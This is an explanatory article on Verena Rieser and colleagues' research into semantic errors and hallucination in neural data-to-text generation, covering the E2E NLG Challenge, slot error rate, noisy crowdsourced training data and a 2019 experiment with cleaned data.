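# Verena Rieser's research on semantic errors and hallucination in neural text generation

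## What it means for generated text to be faithful to its input

Data-to-text generation turns structured input, such as a table or a list of attributes, into sentences. In a spoken assistant that recommends restaurants, for example, one component decides which facts to convey and the generator puts them into English. For years, developers wrote these generators by hand, as rules or as templates with gaps for the facts. Around 2015, researchers began training neural networks to generate the sentences from examples. The networks produced more varied sentences with less manual work, but their fluent output sometimes left out facts, changed them or added facts that weren't in the input.

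A generated text is faithful to its input if it includes all the information in the input and adds nothing the input does not support. Faithfulness requires agreement only with the input, so a faithful text can be false. If a database wrongly lists a pub as a coffee shop, a faithful text would also describe it as a coffee shop. Agreement with the world is called factuality, and it becomes the larger concern with large language models.

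Verena Rieser studied faithfulness as a professor at Heriot-Watt University, working with Ondřej Dušek, Jekaterina Novikova and David Howcroft. This work centres on the E2E NLG Challenge, a shared task in which research groups built generators from the same restaurant data, and on a later experiment with a cleaned version of that data. In 2023 she moved to Google DeepMind where, according to her biography at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation, she founded a team that works on making advanced models safe and usable for diverse communities.

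### How a sequence-to-sequence model produces a sentence

The input in this work is a meaning representation (MR), an unordered set of attributes with values, such as name[Cotto], eatType[coffee shop], near[The Bakers]. Each attribute with its value is called a slot. The training data pair each MR with reference texts, which are sentences people wrote for it. Nobody marks which words express which slot, which makes the data cheap to collect. The model has to learn that link from the pairs alone, and "end-to-end" (E2E) refers to this kind of training.

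The most common design in the challenge was the sequence-to-sequence model, a pair of networks that turns one sequence of tokens into another. *Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings* (Dušek and Jurčíček, 2016) introduced one such model, TGen, which later served as the challenge's baseline.

1. The program swaps rare strings such as restaurant names for placeholders, lays the slots out in a row and converts each token into a vector of numbers.
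2. The first network, the encoder, reads the row from left to right and updates its internal state after each token. This yields one state per input token, h₁ to hₙ.
3. The second network, the decoder, produces the sentence one word at a time. At step t it assigns a weight αₜᵢ to each encoder state and adds them up: cₜ = αₜ₁h₁ + … + αₜₙhₙ. This weighting is called attention. The weights sum to one, so a large weight on "coffee shop" lets that token dominate the sum.
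4. From cₜ and its own current state the decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The chosen word becomes part of the input to the next step, and the sentence ends when the decoder produces an end-of-sentence mark.

Taking the most probable word at every step is greedy decoding. Beam search keeps the n most probable partial sentences instead, extends each by one token, and ranks the results by their total log probability:

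log p(sentence | input) = Σₜ log p(wordₜ | earlier words, input)

This sum measures how probable the words are and has no term for slots. Training only raises the probability of the words in the reference texts. A sentence that omits the location can therefore score higher than a complete one, especially since each extra word adds a negative term. Where the reference texts often leave out a slot, training makes the model likely to leave it out too.

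Attention ties each output word to parts of the input, but it does not ensure that the output covers all of the input. Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016) explained why in *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*. Older phrase-based translation systems kept a checklist of source words. For a four-word sentence, the list began as 0, 0, 0, 0, became 0, 1, 1, 0 once a rule had translated the middle two words, and translation finished only at 1, 1, 1, 1. A neural decoder has no such list and stops when it produces the end mark, even if some source words remain untranslated. Its attention weights add up to one across the input at each step, but nothing makes them add up to one for each input word over the whole sentence. In one of their Chinese examples, the system translated the word for "closed" twice and skipped the word for "were forced to". In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End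 Natural Language Generation*, the final report on the challenge, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) likewise note that a plain sequence-to-sequence model has no way of controlling whether it has expressed every slot.

Designers can add such a check, known as semantic control. TGen does this with a reranker, which scores several candidate texts and picks the one that best matches the input. A classifier judges whether each candidate from the beam expresses each slot value it knows. The program counts the disagreements with the input and subtracts a penalty for them from the candidate's log probability. Dušek and Jurčíček counted semantic errors by hand in 42 outputs on an older, smaller restaurant dataset. Beam search with 100 candidates reduced the errors only from 37 with greedy decoding to 32, while adding the reranker to the same beam reduced them to 19. The reranker can only choose a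 sentence that the beam already contains.

Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) found that feeding the slots to the network again at every step still led to omissions and duplicates. In *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, they built control over which slots are expressed into the network. Their generator, SC-LSTM, carries a vector that records the slots still to be expressed. A learned gate shrinks an entry as the matching words appear, and training penalises whatever is left in the vector at the end of the sentence.

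### Omissions, additions and wrong values

Three systems in the challenge each made a different error on the Cotto input above. TGen gave Cotto "a low price range", which is an addition, meaning content that is not in the input. Gong wrote "Cotto is a place near The Bakers", an omission because it leaves out the type of venue. Sheff2, from a Sheffield team, wrote "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers", which gives the wrong value for the type of venue.

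The slot error rate (SER) puts these errors on one scale. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, define it as

SER = (additions + omissions + wrong values) / slots in the input

Each Cotto output has one error and its input has three slots, so each scores 1/3, or about 33%. For a whole test set, the rate is the total number of errors divided by the total number of slots. This differs from the share of texts that contain errors, which is 100% in this example. The rate can exceed 100%, because a text can invent more items than its input has slots.

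Definitions vary between papers, which affects comparisons. In the challenge report, Dušek and colleagues also count repeated values as errors, so a faithful but repetitive sentence gets a worse score. Wen and colleagues had used an earlier form, which divided the number of missing and redundant slots by the total number of slots and had no term for wrong values. They hardly needed one, because their system generated placeholders and filled in the values afterwards, but their count could not handle yes-or-no slots. The score for the "pub" sentence also depends on convention. Someone without a category for wrong values could count the error as one omission plus one addition and get 2/3, and Dušek and Jurčíček did count some confusions between similar items as two errors.

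In both 2019 papers, a script counts errors by matching text patterns for the values of each attribute. It can miss an unusual paraphrase, and it has no patterns for content outside the restaurant attributes, so it would not count an invented remark about live music.

Ehud Reiter, a specialist in language generation, used the Cotto outputs in a November 2018 blog post and classed all three as "hallucination". In Rieser's papers that word refers only to additions, so a reader of both can easily mistake a statement about omissions for one about invention. Reiter did treat some errors as more serious than others, whereas SER weights them equally. For medical, financial or engineering texts, he called made-up or incorrect content "completely unacceptable" and the omission of important information "very undesirable".

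The same post explains why the field needed such a measure. The usual automatic scores, such as BLEU, measure how many words and short word sequences a generated text shares with reference texts. If the reference is "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers", Reiter thinks the false "pub" sentence would probably score higher than a correct version split over two sentences, because the false one is worded more like the reference.

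### The restaurant data and the 40% figure

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, described the challenge dataset as ten times larger than those then in common use. It has 51,426 pairs of a meaning representation (MR) and a reference text, with 6,039 distinct MRs, according to the corrected count in the 2019 report. The 2017 paper gave 50,602 pairs and 5,751 distinct MRs. The MRs use eight attributes: name, type of venue, food, price range, customer rating, area, a nearby landmark, and whether the place suits families. An MR has 5.74 slots on average.

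Workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower wrote the references. The organisers paid them 2 cents per page, each containing one MR, and expected a page to take about 20 seconds, or $3.60 an hour. They kept to the platform's standard rate because earlier studies had found that higher pay did not improve quality. For a fifth of the data, workers saw icons on a city map instead of a written list of attributes, because a pilot study had shown that pictures produced more natural wording. Workers also left out more information when they were shown pictures, since it is hard to draw an icon that distinguishes a restaurant from other places to eat.

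To control quality, the organisers admitted only workers in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, removed anyone who finished a page in under 20 seconds, and used software to reject duplicates, texts with illegal characters and texts below a minimum length. None of these checks compared the text with the meaning representation (MR) slot by slot. The instructions asked for all the information in the MR, but workers faced no penalty for skipping a slot.

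Semantic noise is a mismatch between a meaning representation (MR) and its reference text in the training data. For example, one MR describes Cotto as a riverside coffee shop that serves English food for less than £20. One worker's reference text puts the shop in the city centre and omits the price. A network trained on that pair learns from both errors as if they were correct.

The often-cited figure that 40% of the E2E data is noisy comes from a hand check of 50 randomly chosen pairs. The reference covered the MR fully in 30 of them, lacked content in 11, and added content in 9. With 20 faulty pairs out of 50, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 54%, so the true share is less certain than it seems when the figure is cited alone. The same check found 3 faulty pairs in 50 in one older restaurant dataset and none in another, so the E2E data is clearly noisier than both.

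Many of the mismatches are also trivial. Dušek and colleagues report that they often concern only the word "restaurant": a worker omits it when the MR contains it, or writes "a riverside French restaurant" when the MR gives no type of venue. They do not say how many of the 20 pairs were of this sort. Such a sentence would not mislead a diner, but it still counts as an error and trains a network to treat the slot as optional.

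In the noise paper by Dušek and colleagues, the pattern-matching script gave a second estimate, an SER of 16.37% for the whole dataset. This is a share of slots, whereas the 40% figure is a share of pairs. At 5.74 slots per MR, 16.37% is nearly one error per pair. If only 40% of pairs were faulty, those pairs would average more than two errors each. Either the noise is concentrated in some badly matched references, or the small sample contained unusually few faulty pairs, or the script counts some correct paraphrases as errors.

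It is also debatable whether a skipped slot is a fault. In 2017 Novikova and colleagues wrote that workers were "allowed to skip" values they thought unimportant. They presented this as a merit of the data because a generator would have to learn which facts deserve mention, a task known as content selection. Two years later the challenge report described the same gaps as noise that systems had to cope with. If the gaps are content selection, a generator that drops a minor slot has imitated the human writers well. The error counts in both 2019 papers instead treat the gaps as noise and require every slot in the input to appear in the text.

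## What the E2E Challenge showed about errors in competing systems

For the E2E NLG Challenge, Dušek, Novikova and Rieser received 62 submissions from 17 institutions in 11 countries, about a third of them from industry. Each team then named one or two primary systems, and people judged the resulting 20 together with TGen, the organisers' baseline. Twelve of the 20 were sequence-to-sequence models, three used other kinds of machine learning, and five used rules or templates.

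The final field probably looks slightly better than the full set of entries. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2018) reports that teams whose systems scored in the lower half could withdraw or hide their names. Two industry groups withdrew and a third asked for anonymity.

The test set was somewhat harder than the training data. Its 630 meaning representations (MRs) had 6.91 slots on average, compared with 5.52 in training, and none of them had appeared in training, even when restaurant names were ignored.

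### How the systems kept track of slots

The most common form of semantic control was a classifier-based reranker like TGen's. Gong, TNT1 and TNT2 were modified versions of TGen, and NLE used a similar check. In the original settings of Dušek and Jurčíček, each mismatch lowered a candidate's log probability by 100 points, enough to outweigh almost any difference in fluency. But the classifier learns from the same noisy pairs as the generator. If many reference texts omit the price, it may learn to accept sentences without one.

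Slug, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, replaced the classifier with a slot aligner, a program that looks for phrases belonging to each slot. Juraska, Karagiannis and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Ensemble Model with Slot Alignment for Sequence-to-Sequence Natural Language Generation*, describe how they collected these phrases from the training data, then added hand-written rules and a dictionary of related words, so that "pasta" counts as a mention of Italian food. Slug multiplies each candidate's score from the network by

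s = N / ((Nᵤ + 1) × (Nₒ + 1))

where N is the number of slots in the input, Nᵤ the number the aligner cannot find in the sentence, and Nₒ the number of slots in the sentence that are not in the input. For a three-slot input, a complete sentence gets 3, a sentence with one omission or one addition gets 1.5, and a sentence with one of each gets 0.75.

ZHAW1 and ZHAW2 used SC-LSTM, whose gate updates the record of unexpressed slots at each word:

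dₜ = rₜ ⊙ dₜ₋₁

Here d is the record, r is the gate, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. An entry in the record can therefore shrink but never grow. Wen and colleagues also added a training penalty for switching off several slots at a single word.

Three teams worked on attention instead. Harv reranked candidates, penalising those in which an input token's total attention exceeded one. This discourages repetition more directly than omission. Zhang used a training penalty to push the same total towards one, and Chen gave the attention mechanism a running record of its past attention. All three methods use attention as a sign that the text has expressed a slot, but a decoder can attend to a slot without mentioning it.

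Rule-based and template-based systems cover the input by design, because the program picks wording for the slots it finds there. The Technical University of Darmstadt team wrote the templates for its system, TUDA, by hand. *E2E NLG Challenge* (Puzikov and Gurevych, 2018) concluded that a template-based model for this task could be developed "in just a few hours". By contrast, three sequence-to-sequence systems, Adapt, TR1 and Sheff2, had no explicit semantic control.

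### How people and a script judged the texts

The organisers collected ratings by magnitude estimation. In its basic form, a person compares a sentence with a reference sentence that has a fixed score, and gives it twice that score if it seems twice as good. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser had extended this method in *RankME* (2018) by also having people score several outputs against each other, which made the ratings more consistent. In the challenge, each crowd worker saw five outputs for one MR, from randomly chosen systems, and scored them on an open-ended scale.

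The evaluation used only the order of the scores. Each ranking of five outputs gives ten pairwise comparisons, so the 2,979 rankings for quality yielded 29,790 comparisons, and naturalness had 42,390. The TrueSkill algorithm estimated each system's strength from these comparisons. The organisers ran it 200 times on different samples and clustered systems whose ranks overlapped.

Workers rated naturalness without seeing the input, judging only whether a native speaker could have written the text. When rating quality, they saw the input and considered grammar, fluency and adequacy together. Dušek and colleagues did not ask separately whether a text was informative, because the training texts themselves often skip slots. A quality score therefore mixes language with content, and workers weighed the two differently. One worker gave 100 to a correct sentence about Cotto and 82 to Sheff2's sentence,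 which wrongly called the coffee shop a pub. In another example, Sheff2 made the same error and also left out the customer rating, and its output scored 20, while the best outputs scored 100.

To count semantic errors directly, the organisers asked crowd workers to mark missing and added information, without checking their answers. They also ran the pattern-matching script. The two counts differ most for the best and worst systems. Annotators judged 74% of TUDA's texts fully correct and the script 100%, while for Sheff2 the figures were 26% and 5%. TUDA's perfect score is partly due to its repetitive wording, which the patterns probably cover completely. But the annotators probably also flagged many correct texts and passed many faulty ones, which would bring high and low scores closer together. Such errors are easy to overlook, and Dušek and colleagues themselves describe a sentence by FORGe3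 about a French restaurant as complete, although it never mentions French food.

### Fluent texts with missing facts

Sheff2 ranked first for naturalness but in the last cluster for quality. The table compares it with eight other systems, using figures from Dušek and colleagues. A range such as 2–4 covers the ranks, out of 21, that a system held in at least 95% of the TrueSkill runs.

| System | Semantic control | Quality rank | Naturalness rank | Fully correct, annotators | Fully correct, script |
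|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug | slot-aligner reranking | 1 | 2–3 | 74% | 91% |
| TUDA | hand-written templates | 2–4 | 5–10 | 74% | 100% |
| Gong | classifier reranking | 2–5 | 9–12 | 74% | 92% |
| TGen | classifier reranking | 3–6 | 4–8 | 69% | 79% |
| ZHAW2 | SC-LSTM gates | 6–8 | 13–17 | 69% | 76% |
| Harv | attention-based reranking | 11–14 | 3–6 | 53% | 54% |
| FORGe3 | templates mined from training texts | 15–16 | 20–21 | 60% | 41% |
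| Zhang | attention penalty in training | 17–19 | 10–12 | 43% | 27% |
| Sheff2 | none | 20–21 | 1 | 26% | 5% |

Sheff2's texts averaged 17 words and punctuation marks, compared with 24 in a sample of the human texts. Short sentences leave less room for awkward phrasing, and people who did not see the input could not tell what was missing. Chen, whose texts were even shorter, also ranked near the top for naturalness and at the bottom for quality. Slug did well on both fluency and faithfulness, so the two do not have to conflict.

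Among the sequence-to-sequence systems, the eight that reranked candidates for coverage, including TGen, all had a higher share of fully correct texts than the five that did not. By the script's count, the share ranged from 54% to 92% for the systems with reranking and from 5% to 50% for those without. The annotators' figures also separate the two groups, but only narrowly, with the lowest system with reranking at 53% and the highest without it at 51%.

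Omissions were more common than additions in every system except TUDA and Gong. For TGen, the script found only omissions in 16% of texts, only additions in 3%, and both in 2%. For Sheff2, 88% of texts had only omissions and 6% had both. The script found no errors in TUDA's texts, but annotators marked only additions in 19% of them and only omissions in 7%. In Gong's texts, the script found additions in 4% and omissions in 2%. These figures have no separate category for wrong values, so a "pub" in place of a coffee shop must appear as an omission, an addition or both.

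Dušek and colleagues suggest that additions and omissions are linked, since systems that add less tend to omit more. For example, the script found no additions in the Zhang system's texts, but found omissions in 73% of them. The link is not strict, though, because Sheff1, which uses one classifier to choose the next slot and another to choose the words for it, had few errors of either kind by the same count.

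Systems with more varied wording were often less accurate. Adapt used 455 distinct words and punctuation marks across the test set, compared with 57 for TUDA and 542 in a sample of human texts, but only about half of Adapt's texts were fully correct. When Juraska and colleagues trained their system only on the more elaborate reference texts, the share of slots it failed to mention rose from 0.4% to 1.6%. Adding back one model trained on all the data returned the rate to 0.4% and produced the most natural texts of the three versions.

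### Why word-overlap scores missed the errors

Dušek and colleagues also scored every system with BLEU and four other measures of word overlap. Within each system, they checked whether the texts with higher overlap scores also received higher human ratings. The correlations were all below 0.2 for both quality and naturalness ratings.

Reiter argued that scores such as BLEU cannot separate harmless differences from serious ones. BLEU measures what share of a text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in a reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. It therefore treats a word that doesn't match the reference the same way whether the word belongs to a good paraphrase, a clumsy phrase, an invented fact or a false one.

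To show the effect with a small calculation, suppose that the only reference is "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers.", that full stops count as words, and that capitalization is ignored.

- "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers." is false and scores 0.44.
- "Cotto is a coffee shop. It is located near The Bakers." is correct and scores 0.48.
- "Near The Bakers there is a coffee shop called Cotto." is also correct and scores 0.36.

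The false sentence scores slightly lower than the two-sentence version because of the penalty for shortness, but higher than the other correct sentence. Reiter had guessed that it would beat the two-sentence version. The challenge had about seven references per input, which makes paraphrases more likely to match. With extra references, omissions can also lower the score less, because a text that skips a slot may match a reference that skips it too.

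The overlap scores also failed to reflect accuracy across whole systems. FORGe1, a grammar-based system, had the lowest average overlap score, although the script found 92% of its texts fully correct. Zhang had the highest score on ROUGE-L, one of the five measures, but omitted information in most of its texts. Gong made fewer errors than TGen but had a lower BLEU score.

In the earlier *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), Novikova, Dušek and colleagues tested 21 automatic measures on the output of three generators and found them usable for comparing whole systems, although none reached even a moderate correlation with human ratings of single texts. The measures worked best on bad output. Word-based measures reached correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 for texts that people rated as poorly informative, but poor ratings made up at most 7% of the data. The E2E Challenge compared far more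 varied designs, including rules and templates whose wording differs from the crowd workers', which may be why overlap scores were misleading there even for comparing whole systems.

Reiter proposed extracting the content of each text and checking it against the input. The organisers' script does this for restaurants, but its patterns do not work in other domains. Overlap scores do not need patterns written for each domain. The survey *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found that they were still the most widely used metrics, although they are known to be unable to measure faithfulness.

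### Separate causes behind the differences

Dušek and colleagues concluded that strong semantic control "seems crucial" for sequence-to-sequence systems, but acknowledged that the comparison was not strictly controlled. The eight reranking systems provide fewer than eight independent tests, since four are TGen or modifications of it and two come from the Slug team. Other changes also affected accuracy. Gong kept TGen's reranker and added a further round of training by reinforcement learning, and its share of fully correct texts, by the script's count, rose from 79% to 92%. ZHAW1 added a classifier and reranking to the gates it shared with ZHAW2, but was less accurate than ZHAW2 by both counts.

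Slug's success is especially hard to attribute to any one method. It combined three networks, reranked their candidates, and trained on extra examples made by splitting reference texts into single sentences. Juraska and colleagues also partly cleaned their data by removing slots from the training input when the aligner could not find them in the reference text. Combining the networks probably contributed little to accuracy on the test set, where one of the three failed to express only 0.25% of slots on its own, while all three together failed to express 0.97%.

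The results also come from a single domain with eight attributes, where writing templates takes little effort. Even a modest change of subject can change which method makes fewer errors. Juraska and colleagues' system had a lower slot error rate than SC-LSTM on descriptions of televisions (1.67% against 2.31%) but a higher one on descriptions of laptops (1.55% against 0.79%). They attribute the higher rate to using placeholders more sparingly.

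Training data could cause errors even in systems without a neural network. FORGe3 made its templates by replacing the slot values in crowd workers' texts with gaps. If a worker had left out the price, the resulting template could omit it for every restaurant that matched. The script found omissions in 55% of FORGe3's texts, and Dušek and colleagues think the noise "probably" carried over from the training data. The same team's FORGe1, which built sentences from a hand-written grammar, had omissions in 8%. TR2 also took its templates from the training data, but 66% of its texts were fully correct by the script's count, against 41% for FORGe3.

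## The 2019 experiment on cleaned training data

The E2E challenge could not measure how much harm the noise in its data had done, because the competing systems differed in too many other ways. In *Semantic Noise Matters*, Dušek and colleagues tested the effect of the noise by training the same generators on the original data and on a cleaned version.

### Rewriting the inputs to fit the texts

Dušek and colleagues repaired mismatched pairs by rewriting the meaning representation (MR) to fit the text, rather than the reverse, because a program can do this. They tuned the patterns in their error-counting script on 500 pairs from the development set, which developers use to check a model during training, and then used the script to produce a corrected MR for every text.

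The worker who put Cotto in the city centre was given an MR with seven slots and expressed five of them correctly: the name, the type of venue, the English food, the low customer rating and the nearby Portland Arms. The script finds no phrase for priceRange[less than £20], so it deletes that slot, and it changes area[riverside] to area[city centre] to match the text. Before cleaning, the pair has one omission and one wrong value, an SER of 2/7, or 29%. After cleaning, the MR has six slots and the text expresses all of them. The new MR gives Cotto a location the organisers didn't intend, but this does no harm because the network only has to learn which words go with which slots.

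The script also makes mistakes. Another worker described Cotto as having "a price range of £20". The script's patterns do not cover this wording, so it deleted the price slot. The text still mentions a price, so the cleaned pair now contains an addition. When Dušek and colleagues checked 200 cleaned training pairs by hand, they found script errors in 39 of them, with an SER of 4.2%. The original training set had an SER of 17.69% by the script's count.

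Noise on this scale also occurs outside the E2E data. Only 61% of the restaurant paraphrases that Howcroft and others collected in 2017 contained all the intended facts and no others.

Cleaning also removes content selection from the task, since every slot in a cleaned meaning representation is supposed to appear in the text. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the Cleaned Version of the E2E Dataset* still says the data requires content selection, which was true only of the original dataset.

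Workers had often described the same MR differently, and the script gave each version its own MR. This raised the number of distinct MRs in the training set from 4,862 to 8,362. Some now matched MRs in the test set, and removing the overlap reduced the training set from 42,061 pairs to 33,525.

### Four generators and two test sets

Three of the four generators were versions of TGen. The first had no reranker. The second had TGen's usual reranker. *Cleaning Semantic Noise in the E2E dataset*, the code release by the GitHub user tuetschek, shows that this reranker's classifier was trained on cleaned data whenever the generator was. The third used the cleaning script to choose among candidates, a method Dušek and colleagues call an oracle reranker. All three shared the same trained network, so any difference between them comes from the reranking. The fourth generator was SC-LSTM, whose gates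 track the slots still to be expressed.

Dušek and colleagues trained each generator five times from different random starting points and averaged the results, which is why some counts below are fractions. They tested the generators on the original test set of 630 MRs and on a cleaned one with more varied MRs. The paper reports 1,358 distinct MRs for the cleaned set in one place and 1,847 in another. The percentages below use the larger number, which fits the published error rates, except that SC-LSTM could process only 1,800 of these MRs.

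| Generator | Training data | SER, original test | Fully correct, original test | SER, cleaned test | Fully correct, cleaned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen, no reranker | original | 15.94% | 30.5% | 10.31% | 59.0% |
| TGen, no reranker | cleaned | 0.97% | 93.9% | 1.72% | 90.3% |
| TGen | original | 4.27% | 78.8% | 4.05% | 79.6% |
| TGen | cleaned | 0.12% | 99.2% | 0.87% | 94.8% |
| TGen, oracle | original | 1.80% | 88.6% | 2.24% | 87.1% |
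| TGen, oracle | cleaned | 0.03% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 95.8% |
| SC-LSTM | original | 31.51% | 1.2% | 35.03% | 2.2% |
| SC-LSTM | cleaned | 29.37% | 2.2% | 31.94% | 4.3% |

### What the 97% measures

The paper's abstract reports that cleaned data can improve semantic correctness "by up to 97%", which is the relative fall in TGen's SER on the original test set, from 4.27% to 0.12%. Cleaning prevented about four errors per hundred slots and raised the number of fully correct texts from 496 to 625 out of 630. On the cleaned test set, the SER fell by 79%, from 4.05% to 0.87%. Without the reranker, it fell by 94% on the original test set and 83% on the cleaned one.

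Cleaning helped more than reranking. TGen made fewer errors when trained on cleaned data without a reranker (0.97%) than when trained on the original data with the oracle (1.80%). A network trained on noisy pairs sometimes generates no complete sentence for the oracle to choose. With the usual reranker, both the generator and the classifier benefit from training on cleaned data. The oracle's rules are fixed, so its error rate fell from 1.80% to 0.03% only because the generator improved.

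SC-LSTM barely improved. Dušek and colleagues suspect that it needs placeholders for more of the slot values than their setup provided. Only about 1% of its texts were fully correct by the script's count, so it is probably a poor test of whether cleaning helps gated designs in general. ZHAW2, which used the same design in the challenge, got 76% of its texts fully correct.

The paper also reports a slight loss of fluency, based on word-overlap scores. TGen's BLEU score, for example, fell from 66.41 to 66.24. But when Dušek and colleagues checked 100 of TGen's texts per version by hand, they found 14 slight disfluencies after training on the original data and 5 after training on the cleaned data.

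### Fewer omissions, few additions to begin with

On the original test set, omissions made up 98% of the errors that cleaning the training data removed from the output of TGen with its reranker. Omitted slots fell from 178.8 to 0.8, while additions fell from 6.0 to 4.2 and wrong values from 1.2 to 0.2. Without the reranker, omissions fell from 686.2 to 24.2, but additions rose from 2.8 to 8.8. The result is therefore not a 97% reduction in hallucination, at least as Rieser's papers use the word.

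Generators also had few chances to make additions on the original test set. Its 630 MRs have eight possible attributes each, or 5,040 in total, and 4,352 of these already have a value. If an addition means giving a value to an empty attribute, only 688 were possible. Before cleaning, TGen added values to about 0.9% of the empty attributes and omitted 4.1% of the filled ones. Additions were still the rarer error, but by less than the raw counts suggest.

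On the cleaned test set, which has more empty attributes, TGen's additions fell from 45.6 to 7.8 and its omissions from 415.4 to 83.0, a drop of about four-fifths in each. Omissions made up 90% of the improvement because there were many more of them to begin with.

Dušek and colleagues also trained TGen on two partly cleaned datasets, one in which the script had repaired only omissions and one in which it had repaired only additions. On the original test set, repairing omissions cut the SER from 4.27% to 0.53%, while repairing additions cut it only to 3.09%. They conclude that repairing omissions had the main effect and reduced both kinds of error. The results on both test sets support the first claim, but the second is doubtful. The table shows the average number of additions in TGen's output.

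| Training data | With reranker, original test | With reranker, cleaned test | No reranker, original test | No reranker, cleaned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 45.6 | 2.8 | 39.4 |
| Only omissions repaired | 2.6 | 42.8 | 6.0 | 49.4 |
| Only additions repaired | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Fully cleaned | 4.2 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 19.0 |

Repairing omissions clearly reduced additions only in the first column, where the numbers are tiny. On the cleaned test set, with the reranker, additions fell from 0.40% of slots to 0.37% when the script repaired only omissions in the training data, and to 0.05% when it repaired only additions. Without the reranker, repairing only omissions made additions more common on both test sets. The paper reports no spread across the five runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the pattern suggests that additions in the training data are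 the main source of additions in the output.

Full cleaning left more additions than repairing additions alone did in every column. The script's mistakes may explain this, because it creates an addition whenever it deletes a slot that the text expresses, as it did with Cotto's £20. Alternatively, a generator trained to write fuller sentences may have more opportunities to add something.

### One script for cleaning and scoring

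The same script cleaned the training data, scored the output and, in the oracle version, also chose the output. A generator could therefore score well just by learning the phrases the script recognises. To test for this, Dušek and colleagues checked 400 TGen outputs by hand, 100 for each version of the training data, without knowing which version each came from. They disagreed with the script on only 2 of the 400. They found 22 omissions in the 100 texts from the original data and none in the 100 from the fully cleaned data, so cleaning did reduce omissions. They found no additions in any of the 400 texts, so the check cannot show whether cleaning affected additions.

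In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020), Dušek and Kasner reused these annotations and found that the script was less reliable on human writing. It correctly classified 99.5% of TGen's outputs as faulty or faultless, but only 88.5% of 200 human-written texts. It flagged every faulty human text, but 22% of the human texts it flagged were faultless. People phrase things in more ways than TGen does, so the script is better at scoring generators than at cleaning human-written data.

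Dušek and Kasner also used the outputs of all 21 systems in the challenge to compare the script with a neural model that judges whether one text follows from another. Of 100 cases where the two disagreed, the script was wrong in 45 and right in 34. Eight of the cases involved remarks outside the script's patterns, such as calling a restaurant "beautiful", so the experiment's counts of additions may be too low.

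Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, trained a classifier to find errors without hand-written patterns. A program made the faulty examples for training by deleting a sentence, inserting one from another text or swapping a value. This approach treats the original training texts as accurate, so it too depends on clean data.

In *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation* (2019), Nie, Yao and colleagues largely avoided the circularity by using different tools for cleaning and scoring. They trained a network to predict the MR from a text, then repeatedly retrained it on the new labels it predicted with the highest confidence. They used the final network to relabel the training data, and scored the generated text with Juraska and colleagues' slot aligner and human judges.

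Cleaning the training data cut the share of texts with errors from a plain sequence-to-sequence model from 69% to 2%, as counted by the aligner. (The paper also gives the first figure as 374 texts out of 630, which would be 59%.) Crowd workers who judged 100 test items put exact matches at 44% before cleaning and 94% after. The omission rate they found fell from 50.65% to 3.36%, while the rate of additions fell only from 4.03% to 2.69%. Most of the gain again came from fewer omissions, although the paper's title refers to hallucination.

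In this study, the aligner still found mismatches in 16% of the training pairs after relabelling, down from 36%, but the generator's errors almost disappeared. Nie and colleagues warn that their method needs original data with only moderate noise, because the network must first learn from the noisy pairs.

### The errors that cleaning left behind

Toyama, Sudoh and Nakamura (2022), in *E2E Refined Dataset*, corrected the meaning representations by hand and counted the labelling errors in earlier versions of the data.

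| Error in the pairs | Original training set | Cleaned training set | Original test set | Cleaned test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 10,931 | 23 | 1,315 | 1 |
| Additions | 10,028 | 4,475 | 16 | 745 |
| Wrong values | 9,290 | 5,795 | 945 | 666 |

The cleaning removed nearly all omissions from the training set but left almost half of the additions and more than half of the wrong values. These comparisons slightly overstate the improvement because the cleaned training set is a fifth smaller. Across all three types, the error rate fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 per pair.

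Some of the remaining errors may be differences in convention. For example, Toyama and colleagues treat "cheap" and "less than £20" as separate values, whereas the 2019 script accepts "cheap" for that price range. They also added labels for cuisines such as Thai and American.

Conventions are a less likely explanation for the test set, where additions rose from 16 to 745. Toyama and colleagues applied their labels to both versions, and the texts are the same in both, so the rise must come from the changed MRs. The most likely reason is that the script deleted slots whose wording it did not recognise. This does not distort the SER on the cleaned test set, because the script compares a generator's output with the MR and does not use the human text. In the training set, however, the same mistakes train a generator to mention things that are not in its input.

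### Accurate data or more varied data

Cleaning made the MRs more accurate and more varied, and either change could have helped. Dušek and colleagues argue that accuracy was responsible, because training on cleaned data also helped on the cleaned test set, where the test inputs are as varied as the training inputs. But the generator trained on the original data had never seen such varied inputs, so this comparison still changes both accuracy and variety. Separating the two effects would require MRs that are as varied as the cleaned ones but still noisy, or accurate but no more varied than the originals. Dušek and colleagues leave this to future work. They also suggest that more complex training examples might explain why repairing omissions helped so much, which is hard to reconcile with their argument for accuracy.

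The results on the original test set are somewhat better evidence that accurate training data reduced errors. The inputs in that set resemble the original training inputs, which should have favored the generator trained on the original data. That generator also had more training pairs, yet it made far more errors than the one trained on the cleaned data.

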